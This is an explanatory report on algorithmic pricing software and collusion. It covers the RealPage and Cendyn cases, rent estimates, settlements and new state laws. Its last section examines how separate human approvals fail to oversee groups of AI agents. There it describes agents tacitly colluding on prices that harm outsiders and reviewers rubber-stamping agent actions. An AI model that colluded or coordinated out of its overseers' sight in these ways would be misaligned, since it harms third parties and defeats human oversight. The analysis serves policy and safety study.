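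A cost of refusing the coordinated rent can also replace some of the threat of punishment that sustains tacit collusion. Suppose two buildings each earn 100 a month at the coordinated rent and 80 at the competitive one, and a building that undercuts the other earns 130 for one month. If refusing is free, the coordinated rent holds only if the weight δ on next month's profit is at least 30 / 50, or 0.6. If refusing costs 10, the minimum falls to 20 / 40, or 0.5. If it costs 30, the manager gains nothing by undercutting, even without punishment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also argued in December 2024 that costly overrides can sustain prices above the competitive level.

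A manager who would rather keep the old rent and wait for the market to recover also has to justify refusing when the software recommends a lower rent. Making refusals difficult could therefore speed up rent cuts in a recession. The overall effect on rents depends on what the software recommends.

### Rents in good years and bad

Calder-Wang and Kim compared the rents and occupancy of buildings with and without such software from 2005 to 2019. Their data covered the 50 largest US metropolitan markets and, by 2019, included 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They used industry surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used which software, and since when. By 2019, users of the software managed 25 percent of the buildings and 34 percent of the apartments.

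High rents among users of the software do not prove coordination, because a landlord with better information also charges more when demand is strong. Suppose an extra tenant costs the landlord nothing, and a building attracts 24 − p/100 tenants in a strong year and 16 − p/100 in a weak one, where p is the monthly rent in dollars. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, a landlord who does not know which kind it is does best by charging $1,000 in both. A landlord who knows does best by charging $1,200 in a strong year and $800 in a weak one.

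| | Weak year | Strong year |
|---|---|---|
| Informed landlord | $800, 8 tenants | $1,200, 12 tenants |
| Uninformed landlord | $1,000, 6 tenants | $1,000, 14 tenants |

The informed landlord charges more and has fewer tenants in the strong year, as a coordinating landlord would. But in the weak year the informed landlord charges less and has more tenants, which coordination cannot explain.

The recession that began in 2008 provided such a test. In 2009, users of the software charged about 4 percent less than comparable non-users. By 2015, when the economy had recovered, they charged about 3 percent more and had lower occupancy. Calder-Wang and Kim see this as strong evidence that the software made rents respond faster to the market in both directions. The evidence from the recovery is extensive, but the evidence from the recession depends heavily on 2009. In their preferred estimates, that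 is the only year in which users charged significantly less, and the rise in users' occupancy that year was not statistically significant.

The researchers then compared neighbourhoods within the same city. Where more buildings used the same program, its users had higher rents and lower occupancy. A 10-point increase in YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood went with rents about 0.4 percent higher and occupancy 0.4 percentage points lower among its users. The differences for LRO were somewhat larger. If the software only improved information, users' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more of the neighbourhood adopts it. Coordination would explain why they moved in opposite directions, but so would higher costs in neighbourhoods where the software was popular.

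### Joint or separate profits

To take costs into account, Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether landlords set rents as if they were maximizing only their own profit or the joint profit of everyone using the same software. Let τ be the weight a landlord gives to the other users' profits. The landlord then maximizes

own profit + τ × (profits of the other users of the same software),

where τ = 0 means separate and τ = 1 joint profit maximization. The test used data from ten cities and had three steps:

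1. Estimate how tenants respond to rents. On average, a building that raises its rent by 1 percent loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raise their rents by 1 percent together, they lose only about 1.3 percent, because fewer tenants can find a cheaper building nearby.
2. Calculate the markup that landlords would choose under each value of τ, and subtract it from the actual rent. The remainder is what an additional tenant must cost the landlord if that value is correct.
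3. Check whether unexplained changes in these implied costs are related to things that should affect markups but not costs, such as how many similar apartments are nearby. Under the correct value of τ, there should be no relationship.

The table shows the results for full coordination. A value above 1.96 means joint profit maximization fits the data significantly better than the alternative.

| Group maximizing joint profit | Alternative | Years | Test result |
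|---|---|---|---|
| LRO users | Separate profits | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| YieldStar users | Separate profits | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| All users after the takeover of LRO | Separate profits | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| LRO and YieldStar users together | Each group by itself | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

(The text of the paper gives 2.67 and 2.93 for the first two results, which leads to the same conclusion.)

Before the takeover, rents thus looked coordinated among users of the same program, with no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. One company often manages buildings for several owners, but the first two results also hold when the researchers treat all buildings under one management company as a single seller.

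These results are the best available evidence that common software coordinated rents. But the test only compares two models, and the better one can still be wrong. The test is also less suited to measuring how much landlords coordinated. In their slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, Calder-Wang and Kim warn that their findings are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

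### Why the estimates range from $25 to $70

The abstract of the paper by Calder-Wang and Kim puts the effect of coordination at $25 per apartment a month, while their slides give $53. The two figures answer different questions:

- **$24.90** is the difference in markup in 2019 if YieldStar users maximized their joint profit and LRO users separately maximized theirs, compared with every landlord maximizing its own profit. It equals about 1.4 percent of the average rent.
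- **$53.10** is the difference if all customers of the merged company had maximized their joint profit as one group. It equals about 3 percent of the average rent.

For the years in the data, $25 is a better estimate than $53, which assumes full coordination across the merged company. RealPage said it kept the two programs and their databases separate, and the test found no significant evidence of full coordination. But the slides present $53 as the average effect without mentioning the assumption.

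The paper multiplies $24.90 by 4.2 million apartments to reach about $105 million a month. That is roughly $1.26 billion a year, not the $1.5 billion the paper reports.

Calder-Wang and Kim consider their estimate a lower bound, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do. But the calculation assumes that all users fully maximized their joint profit. If managers refused many of the recommendations needed to do this, the actual effect on users' rents would have been smaller.

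The Council of Economic Advisers' estimate was much higher, at $70 a month for 2023, or $3.8 billion for the year. Its analysis assumed that users of the same program coordinated, citing earlier work by Calder-Wang and Kim, so it is not independent evidence of coordination.

The council's estimate of $70 is probably higher than the other study's $25 because the council estimated demand more simply, using data for whole metropolitan areas instead of individual buildings. Higher rents cannot explain the gap, since the council put its estimate at 4 percent of rent, which implies an average rent of about $1,750, slightly below the other study's $1,798. The grouping of users doesn't explain it either, because both calculations treat YieldStar and LRO users as separate groups.

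### Better information, wrong estimates and full buildings

Landlords' use of competitors' data can change rents even if every landlord maximizes only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for separating this effect from collusion. This is hard because researchers don't know what each landlord learned from the software.

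The method uses a Bayes correlated equilibrium, which extends the correlated equilibrium to players who are uncertain about the market. It covers every outcome that could arise in a single round if each landlord made its best choice given any private information it might have. The researchers work out which costs would make the observed rents consistent with such an outcome. If those costs are plausible, better information might be enough to explain the rents. If the rents are too high for any plausible costs, the explanation has to include something like a threat of punishment. Some rents will probably remain ambiguous, because the method produces a range of possible costs.

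Software can also raise rents by misjudging demand, the main risk that Ershov and Lyons found in custom-written algorithms. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines this problem, using Calder-Wang and Kim's rental demand model as one test case.

A small error can have a large effect. If a 1 percent increase in rent costs a building e percent of its tenants, and an additional tenant costs the landlord c, the most profitable rent is

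p = c × e / (e − 1).

If c = $1,000 and e = 3.26, the estimated average, the best rent is about $1,442. If the software underestimates e as 3.0, it recommends $1,500. That $58 error is more than twice the estimated effect of coordination.

Doane and colleagues argue that it is still unsettled whether algorithmic pricing raised rents, and that the case and its remedies deserve closer scrutiny if the effect was slight. Limited space in existing buildings may have kept the effect of coordination small. Landlords who coordinate on higher rents have to accept more empty apartments, so coordination may not be profitable.

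Suppose every building in a city is full at a rent of $1,800, and each additional tenant costs the landlord $300 a month. If all the buildings raise their rents by 1 percent and lose 1.3 percent of their tenants, a building with 100 apartments loses about $563 in rent and saves $390 in costs, so even a single owner of all the buildings would not raise the rent. By the same formula, a joint increase is profitable only if an additional tenant costs more than about $415.

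Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates imply far higher costs. If a landlord maximizes its own profit, an average rent of $1,798 and an e of 3.26 imply a cost of about $1,250 per additional tenant. That seems high for a building that already exists. Calder-Wang and Kim partly address this by letting the cost rise steeply as a building fills. But if much of the implied cost reflects a shortage of apartments, coordination would raise rents by less than they calculate.

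On the other hand, average occupancy in their ten cities was about 95 percent, and users of the software had lower occupancy where more of their neighbours also used it. Some vacancies are unavoidable when tenants move, but one would expect this pattern if landlords had given up tenants for higher rents.

### What freer overrides would have changed

None of these studies shows what rents would have been if managers had overridden the software more often or more easily. Calder-Wang and Kim had annual rent and occupancy data for each building and knew whether its management company used the software. They did not have the daily recommendations or the managers' responses, so they could not compare managers who often refused with managers who rarely did. Their $25 estimate compares two models of how landlords maximize profit, so it does not measure the effect of making recommendations easier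 to refuse.

The effect of making refusals easier depends on why rents were high. If the software recommended coordinated rents or misjudged demand, a manager could gain by charging less, although the gain from undercutting coordinated rents might end soon, once competitors responded. If the software only provided better information, its recommended rent was already the best one for the building, and a well-informed manager would have no reason to refuse it.

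The settlement bars RealPage from impeding overrides and also restricts its use of competitors' data, so if rents fall, either change could be the cause.

RealPage's past records could provide a better one. Some pricing advisers probably challenged refusals more often than others. If RealPage assigned advisers to buildings roughly at random, researchers could compare the rents of buildings with strict and lenient advisers. They would have to compare whole neighbourhoods as well as individual buildings, because when a lenient adviser lets one building cut its rent, competing buildings may cut theirs in response.

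## How law treats a recommendation that can be refused

RealPage answers its critics by pointing out that landlords can reject its recommendations. Casino-hotels facing similar lawsuits over room rates make the same argument. Courts disagree about how much weight this argument deserves, because a firm that can refuse a price may still have agreed with its competitors to accept it.

### Agreement and acceptance

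Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Tacit collusion involves no agreement, so it does not by itself violate Section 1.

Direct proof of an agreement is rare. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, said plaintiffs can instead point to parallel conduct, such as simultaneous price increases, together with "plus factors" that suggest coordination. Plus factors include a motive to collude, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy.

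When competitors all deal with one software vendor, lawyers describe the arrangement as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Plaintiffs have to show a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers.

Defendants argue that a firm that can reject any recommendation still controls its own price, so buying the software is not an agreement about prices. In a March 2024 brief in the Atlantic City hotel case, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission replied that competitors can break the law by agreeing to use shared recommendations, even if each of them sometimes charges a different price. An ordinary cartel is also illegal even though its members can depart from the agreed price. The Third Circuit later applied the same principle, quoting the statement "Prices are fixed when they are agreed upon" from a 1942 Supreme Court decision.

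This reply defeats the defence only where there is other evidence of an agreement. Three sellers who agree to charge what the software recommends still have an agreement if one of them later overrides a recommendation. But there is no agreement if each bought the software without regard to the others, however often they follow its advice. The freedom to refuse a recommendation is therefore weak evidence for or against an agreement.

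In the rental case, the government alleges that the agreement came before any recommendation. The Department of Justice set out this theory in July 2026, when it proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. It alleges that Willow Bridge and its competitors agreed with RealPage to use its software as designed, understanding that this would probably align their prices. It also alleges that sharing confidential data was illegal in itself. Neither claim depends on how many recommendations the landlords accepted.

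### One software company, two hotel cases

Guests of casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City brought separate lawsuits over pricing software from the company Cendyn. In both, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before the guests could demand internal records. At that stage, a court assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they make a violation plausible.

The Las Vegas case, Gibson v. Cendyn, failed. On appeal, the guests relied on the licensing agreements between Cendyn and each hotel instead of an agreement among the hotels, according to Global Compliance News. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025 because the licences did not require hotels to follow the recommendations. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit rejects Vegas hotel algorithmic price fixing claims* (2025) quotes the court's finding that hotels could still price rooms "in accordance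 with their own judgment". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026.

The Atlantic City complaint, in Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars, alleged that Cendyn's Rainmaker software received each hotel's confidential prices and occupancy in real time, processed them along with competitors' data, and uploaded the recommended rates directly into the hotel's system. According to the complaint, hotels could override a rate, but only selected staff had permission, and Cendyn told them to reserve overrides for "need and extreme circumstances". The complaint alleged that Cendyn also scored hotels on how often they overrode the software.

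A trial court dismissed this case in September 2024, and the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on July 29, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim past the dismissal stage. The case goes back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence for their allegations.

| | Las Vegas, appeals court | Atlantic City, trial court | Atlantic City, appeals court |
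|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse | Licences left hotels free to set their own rates | Counted against an agreement | Does not rule out an agreement |
| Pooled confidential data | Not alleged | Not alleged | Alleged, and supports the claim |
| Acceptance of recommendations | Licences did not require it | Hotels still exercised their own authority | A 90 percent rate supports the claim |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case dismissed | Dismissal reversed |

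The trial court and the Third Circuit read the complaint in the Atlantic City case differently. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, quotes the trial court's finding that the complaint did not allege that the hotels' data were "pooled or otherwise commingled". The Third Circuit thought that processing a hotel's data "along with" its competitors' was close enough to pooling. It did not think guests should have to explain how proprietary software works before they could see the vendor's records.

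The trial court also objected that the hotels had signed up over fourteen years, which made a joint decision seem unlikely. The Third Circuit replied that the alleged conspiracy concerned how the hotels used the software from 2018 on. A program that learns from new data might also start coordinating prices only after later customers join.

*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the Supreme Court might now review the issue. But the two appeals courts disagree less than their results imply. The Las Vegas guests had stopped arguing that the hotels agreed with each other, and Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic collusion theories* (2025) notes that they did not allege any use of competitors' confidential information. A court could accept both rulings by distinguishing the cases on whether competitors'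 data was pooled.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the defendants, had asked whether petrol stations would be colluding if they used the same spreadsheet formulas. The Third Circuit distinguished that example because the stations would not be sending a central party confidential data and getting it back as recommended prices. The judges borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission: if "a guy named Bob" may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing strategy and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

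### What a 90 percent acceptance rate can prove

According to the complaint, Cendyn said that its clients charge the recommended rate 90 percent of the time. The Third Circuit treated this as support for the claim of an agreement, and added that such claims might well fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations. Acceptance rates could therefore decide later cases, although they are hard to interpret.

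The acceptance rate depends heavily on the default. If the software uploads its prices automatically, as it allegedly did in Atlantic City, a price that nobody looked at counts as accepted. The acceptance rate also depends on how acceptance is defined. By RealPage's own narrow count, landlords rejected at least half of its recommendations. A defendant would call that routine departure, but a plaintiff would reply that most of the rents were still close to the recommendations. A hotel that always charged a dollar less than recommended would have an acceptance rate of zero but almost the same pass-through.

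A high acceptance rate also does not show why hotels accepted the recommendations. The Third Circuit found the 90 percent figure especially significant because overriding was difficult. That reasoning makes sense for deciding whether the hotels had handed their pricing to Cendyn, but not whether their managers agreed with the prices.

The guests also rely on prices and occupancy. From 2017 to 2019, the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell 8 percent while their room revenue rose about 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. Casino-hotels have a special reason to fill their rooms, because the people who stay there gamble. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation but collusion for the hotels' willingness to keep rates high.

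There is at least one other. Suppose a hotel sells a − bp rooms at a rate of p, has no costs, and earns a further g from each guest's gambling. Its profit is (p + g)(a − bp), and the most profitable rate is

p = (a/b − g) / 2.

If gambling profit per guest falls by $40, the most profitable room rate rises by $20 and occupancy falls, even if the hotel ignores its competitors. A footnote in the ruling shows that casino revenue fell from about 72 percent of the industry's total in 2017 to 55 percent in 2019. That does not show how much each guest gambled, but it makes the explanation worth checking. Hard Rock, a defendant that opened in 2018, also did not fit the pattern, because its rates had no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose. The guests did not have to rule out such explanations for their case to proceed, but they may have to later.

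### Settlements in the rental cases

Pooled data was also central to the renters' lawsuit against RealPage and its customers. In December 2023, a federal court in Tennessee allowed the main claims to proceed, largely because landlords had supplied confidential data knowing that their competitors did the same.

That court has approved the renters' settlements, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, so it will not decide whether the landlords colluded. One legal expert quoted there called the settlements "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. Several state cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents whom the settlements cover. The District's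 case was due to go to trial in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### Testing whether competitors adopted the software together

Acceptance rates describe what firms did after they bought the software, whereas the test Harrington proposed in 2024 concerns the decision to buy it and starts from what the vendor offers.

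A firm deciding alone whether to buy pricing software compares its profit with and without it. If the software raised its users' average price, firms without it would gain too, because some customers would switch to them, so higher prices give a single firm little reason to buy. The vendor does better by fitting prices more closely to changes in demand, which leaves the average price the same however many firms buy the software. Firms deciding together compare a market where they all use the software with one where none do, so they value a higher average price. The software can raise that price further as more of them join.

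A court could therefore check whether users' average prices rise as more firms use the program. Calder-Wang and Kim found that YieldStar users charged higher rents in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the program. By Harrington's test, this points to coordinated adoption, unless costs were also higher there. The fourteen-year period that the trial court saw as a weakness in the Atlantic City guests' case could supply data for the same test. The test would favour the guests if, after allowing for changes in demand, existing users raised their rates each time another hotel joined.

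The test requires no information about overrides, but it depends on the vendor's incentives. A vendor that earns a commission on its customers' revenue might recommend higher prices as its market share grew, even if the customers had never coordinated.

### What the RealPage judgment requires

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage is now a court order. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the approval on May 18, though its summary called the approval preliminary. A Justice Department (2026) court filing of July 6 confirms that the final judgment was "entered" but does not give the date.

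The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which RealPage accepted in November 2025, contains three main terms on human control:

- **Rejecting a recommendation.** RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede overrides "in any way". It also may not reward users for accepting recommendations, or its own staff for getting them to accept.
- **Automatic acceptance.** RealPage may offer this feature only if each user sets the limits, including the largest increase and decrease that the software can accept by itself.
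- **Symmetric limits.** The software restricts how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's. The percentage must be the same in both directions, and the user chooses it. Users must also be able to let recommendations fall below the software's market range by as much as they can rise above it.

Suppose the software can raise a recommended rent by up to 3 percent a day but lower it by only 1 percent. A recommendation that rises from $2,000 to $2,060 in one day then takes three days to come back down. With a limit of 3 percent in both directions, it takes one. A symmetric limit removes this upward bias, but a program designed to reach a coordinated rent can still do so.

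The other two terms also have gaps. A landlord can set such wide limits for automatic acceptance that hardly any recommendations need a person's approval. The ban on impeding overrides applies to RealPage, not to a property manager's boss. The judgment expressly lets owners and management companies use the software to record why someone rejected a recommendation, so a regional manager can still demand a written reason for every refusal, and much of the burden of refusing would remain.

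Separate terms restrict the data RealPage may use. It may no longer use other owners' confidential data when it calculates a rent, except in limited cases where a building lacks enough data of its own. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The models may not identify differences between areas smaller than a state.

The ban on using competitors' data to calculate rents does not cover information that landlords enter themselves. A landlord can still type in what nearby buildings charge and get a recommendation based on it, as long as RealPage does not share the information with other owners or train its models on it. RealPage's LRO program relied mainly on such information, and Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination among its users too.

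The proposed settlement with Willow Bridge deals almost entirely with data and the choice of software. As the Department of Justice describes it, the settlement has no rule about overrides, but it bars Willow Bridge from using outside software that sets minimum rents or limits recommended decreases on the basis of competitors' rents.

### Coercion in California, shared software in New York

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 1, 2026, makes it illegal to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm if the user or distributor "coerces another person to set or adopt a recommended price" (quoted in California Energy Commission, 2026). The provision does not mention an agreement among competitors, so a vendor that pressured its customers could violate it even if the customers had never coordinated.

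The law covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025) notes that the law does not define "coerce". A threat to cancel a customer's contract would probably qualify, but having to write down a reason for refusing, or knowing that an adviser may call one's boss, might not. The RealPage judgment is clearer because it bars anything that discourages a refusal.

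The California law also makes lawsuits easier to start. Plaintiffs must show that a conspiracy is plausible, but they do not have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

New York bans the shared software itself, but only for residential rents. The bill published by the New York State Senate targets software that performs a "coordinating function", which Rosenberg & Estis, a New York law firm, describes as combining information from different owners to recommend rents or other terms. Landlords are liable if they know that their software does this, or know of a substantial risk that it does. HSF Kramer's *New York's prohibition on algorithmic rental pricing programs goes into effect* (2025) describes the law, in force since December 15, 2025, more broadly as a ban on setting rents with AI-driven programs.

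The New York law covers software that performs this function "on its own or with human assistance", so it still applies when a person sets the rent after seeing the software's recommendation. According to Rosenberg & Estis, it also applies whether the information is public or private.

### Easier refusal or different advice

| Measure | Makes refusal easier? | Changes the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage: no impeding overrides or rewarding acceptance | Yes | No |
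| RealPage: user-set limits on automatic acceptance | Somewhat | No |
| RealPage: symmetric limits | No | Yes, mainly how fast it can fall |
| RealPage: restrictions on data | No | Yes |
| California: ban on coercion | Yes, if courts define coercion broadly | No |
| New York: ban on shared rental software | No | Yes, by removing it |

The best evidence for making recommendations easier to refuse comes from the experiment by Normann and colleagues, in which free overrides lowered prices. But refusing was also free in Hunold and Werner's experiment, where the harsh rule did not lower prices on average. Free refusal lowers prices only if enough people want to charge less than the software recommends, and in a recession it can delay rent cuts.

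Changing the advice does not depend on managers' wishes, but the RealPage judgment may not change it enough. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, hiding a rival's past prices from one of the two sellers removed most of the excess over the competitive price. Under the judgment, RealPage loses much less information, because it can still use advertised rents. In tests by Calvano and colleagues, self-learning programs needed only their rivals' past prices to keep their own prices high.

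New York's law goes further by covering public information, so it has a better chance of ending coordination through shared software. It also deprives tenants of any benefit from better-informed landlords, such as the lower rents that users of the software charged in 2009.

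## Why separate approvals do not amount to oversight of a group

People increasingly use AI agents to write software, negotiate and bid for them. The usual safeguard, as in advisory pricing, is that a person approves the actions the agent proposes. When these people's outcomes depend on one another, their agents can together cause harm that none would cause alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and includes the German petrol stations as a case study of collusion.

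Each overseer usually sees only one agent's proposals. Coordination depends on how all the proposals fit together, so it can go unreviewed even when ten people each review a proposal carefully.

### Approving what is good for the client

Suppose ten sawmills buy logs from local landowners. Each mill has an AI agent that recommends what to offer and a manager who approves the offer. If the mills competed, they would pay 100 per load, but all ten agents recommend 90. Each mill buys ten loads a week, so it saves 100 a week, and the landowners together lose 1,000 a week.

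A manager who offered 91 would get more logs this week, but the other agents would then raise their offers, and the mill would soon be paying 100 again. So if the manager cares enough about later savings, approving 90 is best for the mill. All ten managers can reach this conclusion without speaking to each other. No manager works for the landowners, who bear the whole cost.

More careful review would not help the landowners, because a careful manager would see that the low price is worth keeping, while a careless one might offer 91 and set off competition. To protect the landowners, a manager would have to know what the other agents recommend and what the competitive price is, and then act against the employer's interest.

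The theory and some of the experiments on pricing support this reasoning for sellers. Extending it to agents that negotiate contracts or share computing capacity is an inference. Retaliation requires parties to meet repeatedly and see each other's actions, and one or both conditions may be missing in those settings.

### Ten overseers who each accept nine times in ten

If each of the ten managers accepts a recommendation with probability 0.9, whether the coordination survives a round depends on how many refusals would break it and whether the managers refuse at the same time.

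If the managers decide independently and a single refusal breaks the coordination, it survives with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If it can tolerate up to two refusals, the probability is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.93,

where the three terms cover no refusals, one and two. If the managers always accept or refuse together, the probability is simply 0.9.

| Each manager accepts | All ten must accept | Two may refuse | All decide alike |
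|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 38% | 70% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% | 90% |
| 97% | 74% | 99.7% | 97% |

If coordination needs every member to accept, a group with a 90 percent acceptance rate can fail to coordinate in two rounds out of three or coordinate nearly always, depending on whether its members accept independently or in unison. A group that accepts 70 percent of recommendations in unison sustains coordination twice as often as a group whose members each accept 90 percent independently.

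Coordination can usually survive more refusals when products differ, as apartments do, than when they are identical. The table does not show what happens after coordination fails. A failure has little effect if coordination restarts in the next round, but in the experiment by Normann and colleagues, overrides sometimes prolonged a punishment for many rounds.

Managers may decide alike because they see the same explanation from the same vendor, use the same default setting or react to the same news. An authority cannot tell this from the acceptance rate. It would need to know which recommendations each manager refused and when, to check whether the refusals coincided.

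### How often people approve what AI agents propose

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the whole plans the agent presents.

Careful users could also produce the 97 percent approval rate, since most requests concern routine commands. If only three in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 97. In a more informative experiment, 1,053 paid testers saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6 percent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

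The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automatic check would replace most of these requests. The check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

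Independent research also finds frequent approval without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 percent often approved at least one of seven types of action this way. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so careful review of code did not carry over to actions. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70 against 43 percent). The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

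Some approvals are uninformed because the request does not show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information for the user to make a meaningful decision. A request to run a script, for example, does not show what the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

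All these studies concern one person and that person's agents. They do not measure whether different users' approvals coincide, or how the approved actions affect outsiders. Applying their findings to coordination therefore requires an inference, but a fairly strong one. If most people miss a dangerous command written out in front of them, they are unlikely to notice a harmful pattern that appears only when someone compares ten agents' proposals.

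Automatic checks change the problem but do not solve it. Anthropic's check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, so a slightly lower offer for logs would probably look routine. If one company's check reviews the actions of ten competitors, their approvals are no longer ten separate decisions, and the group moves towards the last column of the table, where everyone accepts or refuses together.

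### Advisers and delegates in a negotiation

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared forms of AI assistance among people whose outcomes depended on each other. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and did not know the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two decided privately whether to accept it.

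Every group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model:

- **Advisor.** The model recommended an action, which the player could accept or change.
- **Coach.** The player drafted an action and the model commented on it.
- **Delegate.** The model acted for the player, who could not change its decision.

In each game, players could also ignore the help and act by themselves.

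44 percent of participants chose the Advisor and 19 percent chose the Delegate when asked which they would use again. Players asked the Advisor for help with 55 percent of their offers and sent 70.6 percent of the recommended offers unchanged, so unchanged recommendations made up only about 39 percent of all their offers. When players changed a recommendation, they made the trade smaller more often than larger.

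In an earlier study, people without AI achieved 53.7 percent of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the Delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the Advisor and 2.6 for the Coach. The paper's abstract reports the Delegate's effect as significant, but it is not significant after correction for testing three forms of help (p = 0.10). The estimate also looks too high, because it would put these groups above the 59.5 percent that AI agents achieved by themselves in simulations, even though players delegated only about half of their offers.

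Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter", in which players using the Advisor or the Coach weakened or ignored good proposals. Their data only partly support this. Accepted trades that began with AI help were worth about as much with the Advisor (3.20) as with the Delegate (3.29). The difference was larger for trades that people proposed without help, which were worth 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to play by hand when the alternative was to give up control.

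If people do weaken coordinated proposals, the effect on outsiders depends on what the coordination is for. In the chip game, the players gained and nobody else lost, so smaller trades protected no one. The same caution among sawmill managers could help the landowners. A person who makes every proposal a little more conservative does not distinguish between these cases.

A deal can be lopsided even when everyone affected has approved it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal. The researchers labelled some players as AI, although all were people. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less than those labelled as human. They also earned less in deals that all three players had accepted, although the researchers had not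 planned that comparison. A player who can be left out has reason to accept a poor share, so unanimous approval is weak evidence that a deal treats everyone equally.

### The same warning for everyone

In a congestion game, AI agents caused harm by making the same choice when they should have made different ones. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents based on one small GPT model choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. If n of N drivers choose a road, the trip takes

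20 + 80 × n / N minutes.

If the agents split evenly between the two roads, every trip takes 60 minutes. When they received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch to that road. The average rose to 95 minutes because about 96 percent of the agents took the other road instead. They stayed there for the rest of the game.

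With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would need 26.4. The agents had no human overseers, but an overseer who looked only at the client's own travel time would have had good reason to override the choice of the crowded road. Overseers who judge by the client's gain could therefore correct this failure, but the same attitude leads the sawmill managers to keep their own failure in place.

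They would still have to avoid all overriding at once. If 22 of the 47 switched, both roads would carry 25 drivers and every trip would take 60 minutes. If all 47 switched, everyone would be on the other road and the trip would take 100 minutes. Something similar happened when the researchers replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times. Nearly all the agents chose the road that had been emptier the day before, which moved the traffic jam to that road.

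People avoided the problem without any central plan. In twelve groups of 20, the average trip took about 62 minutes, whether participants saw the warning or only the previous day's travel times. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually went against it, so their choices roughly balanced. In 24 other groups of people and AI agents, everyone received the tip and the warning, and people learned to take the road the agents avoided.

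| AI agents among 20 drivers | Average trip | People's trips | Agents' trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |

When there were ten agents, their trips took nine minutes longer than the people's, even though the group average looks almost ideal. If the agents had been driving for clients, those clients would have had the longer trips.

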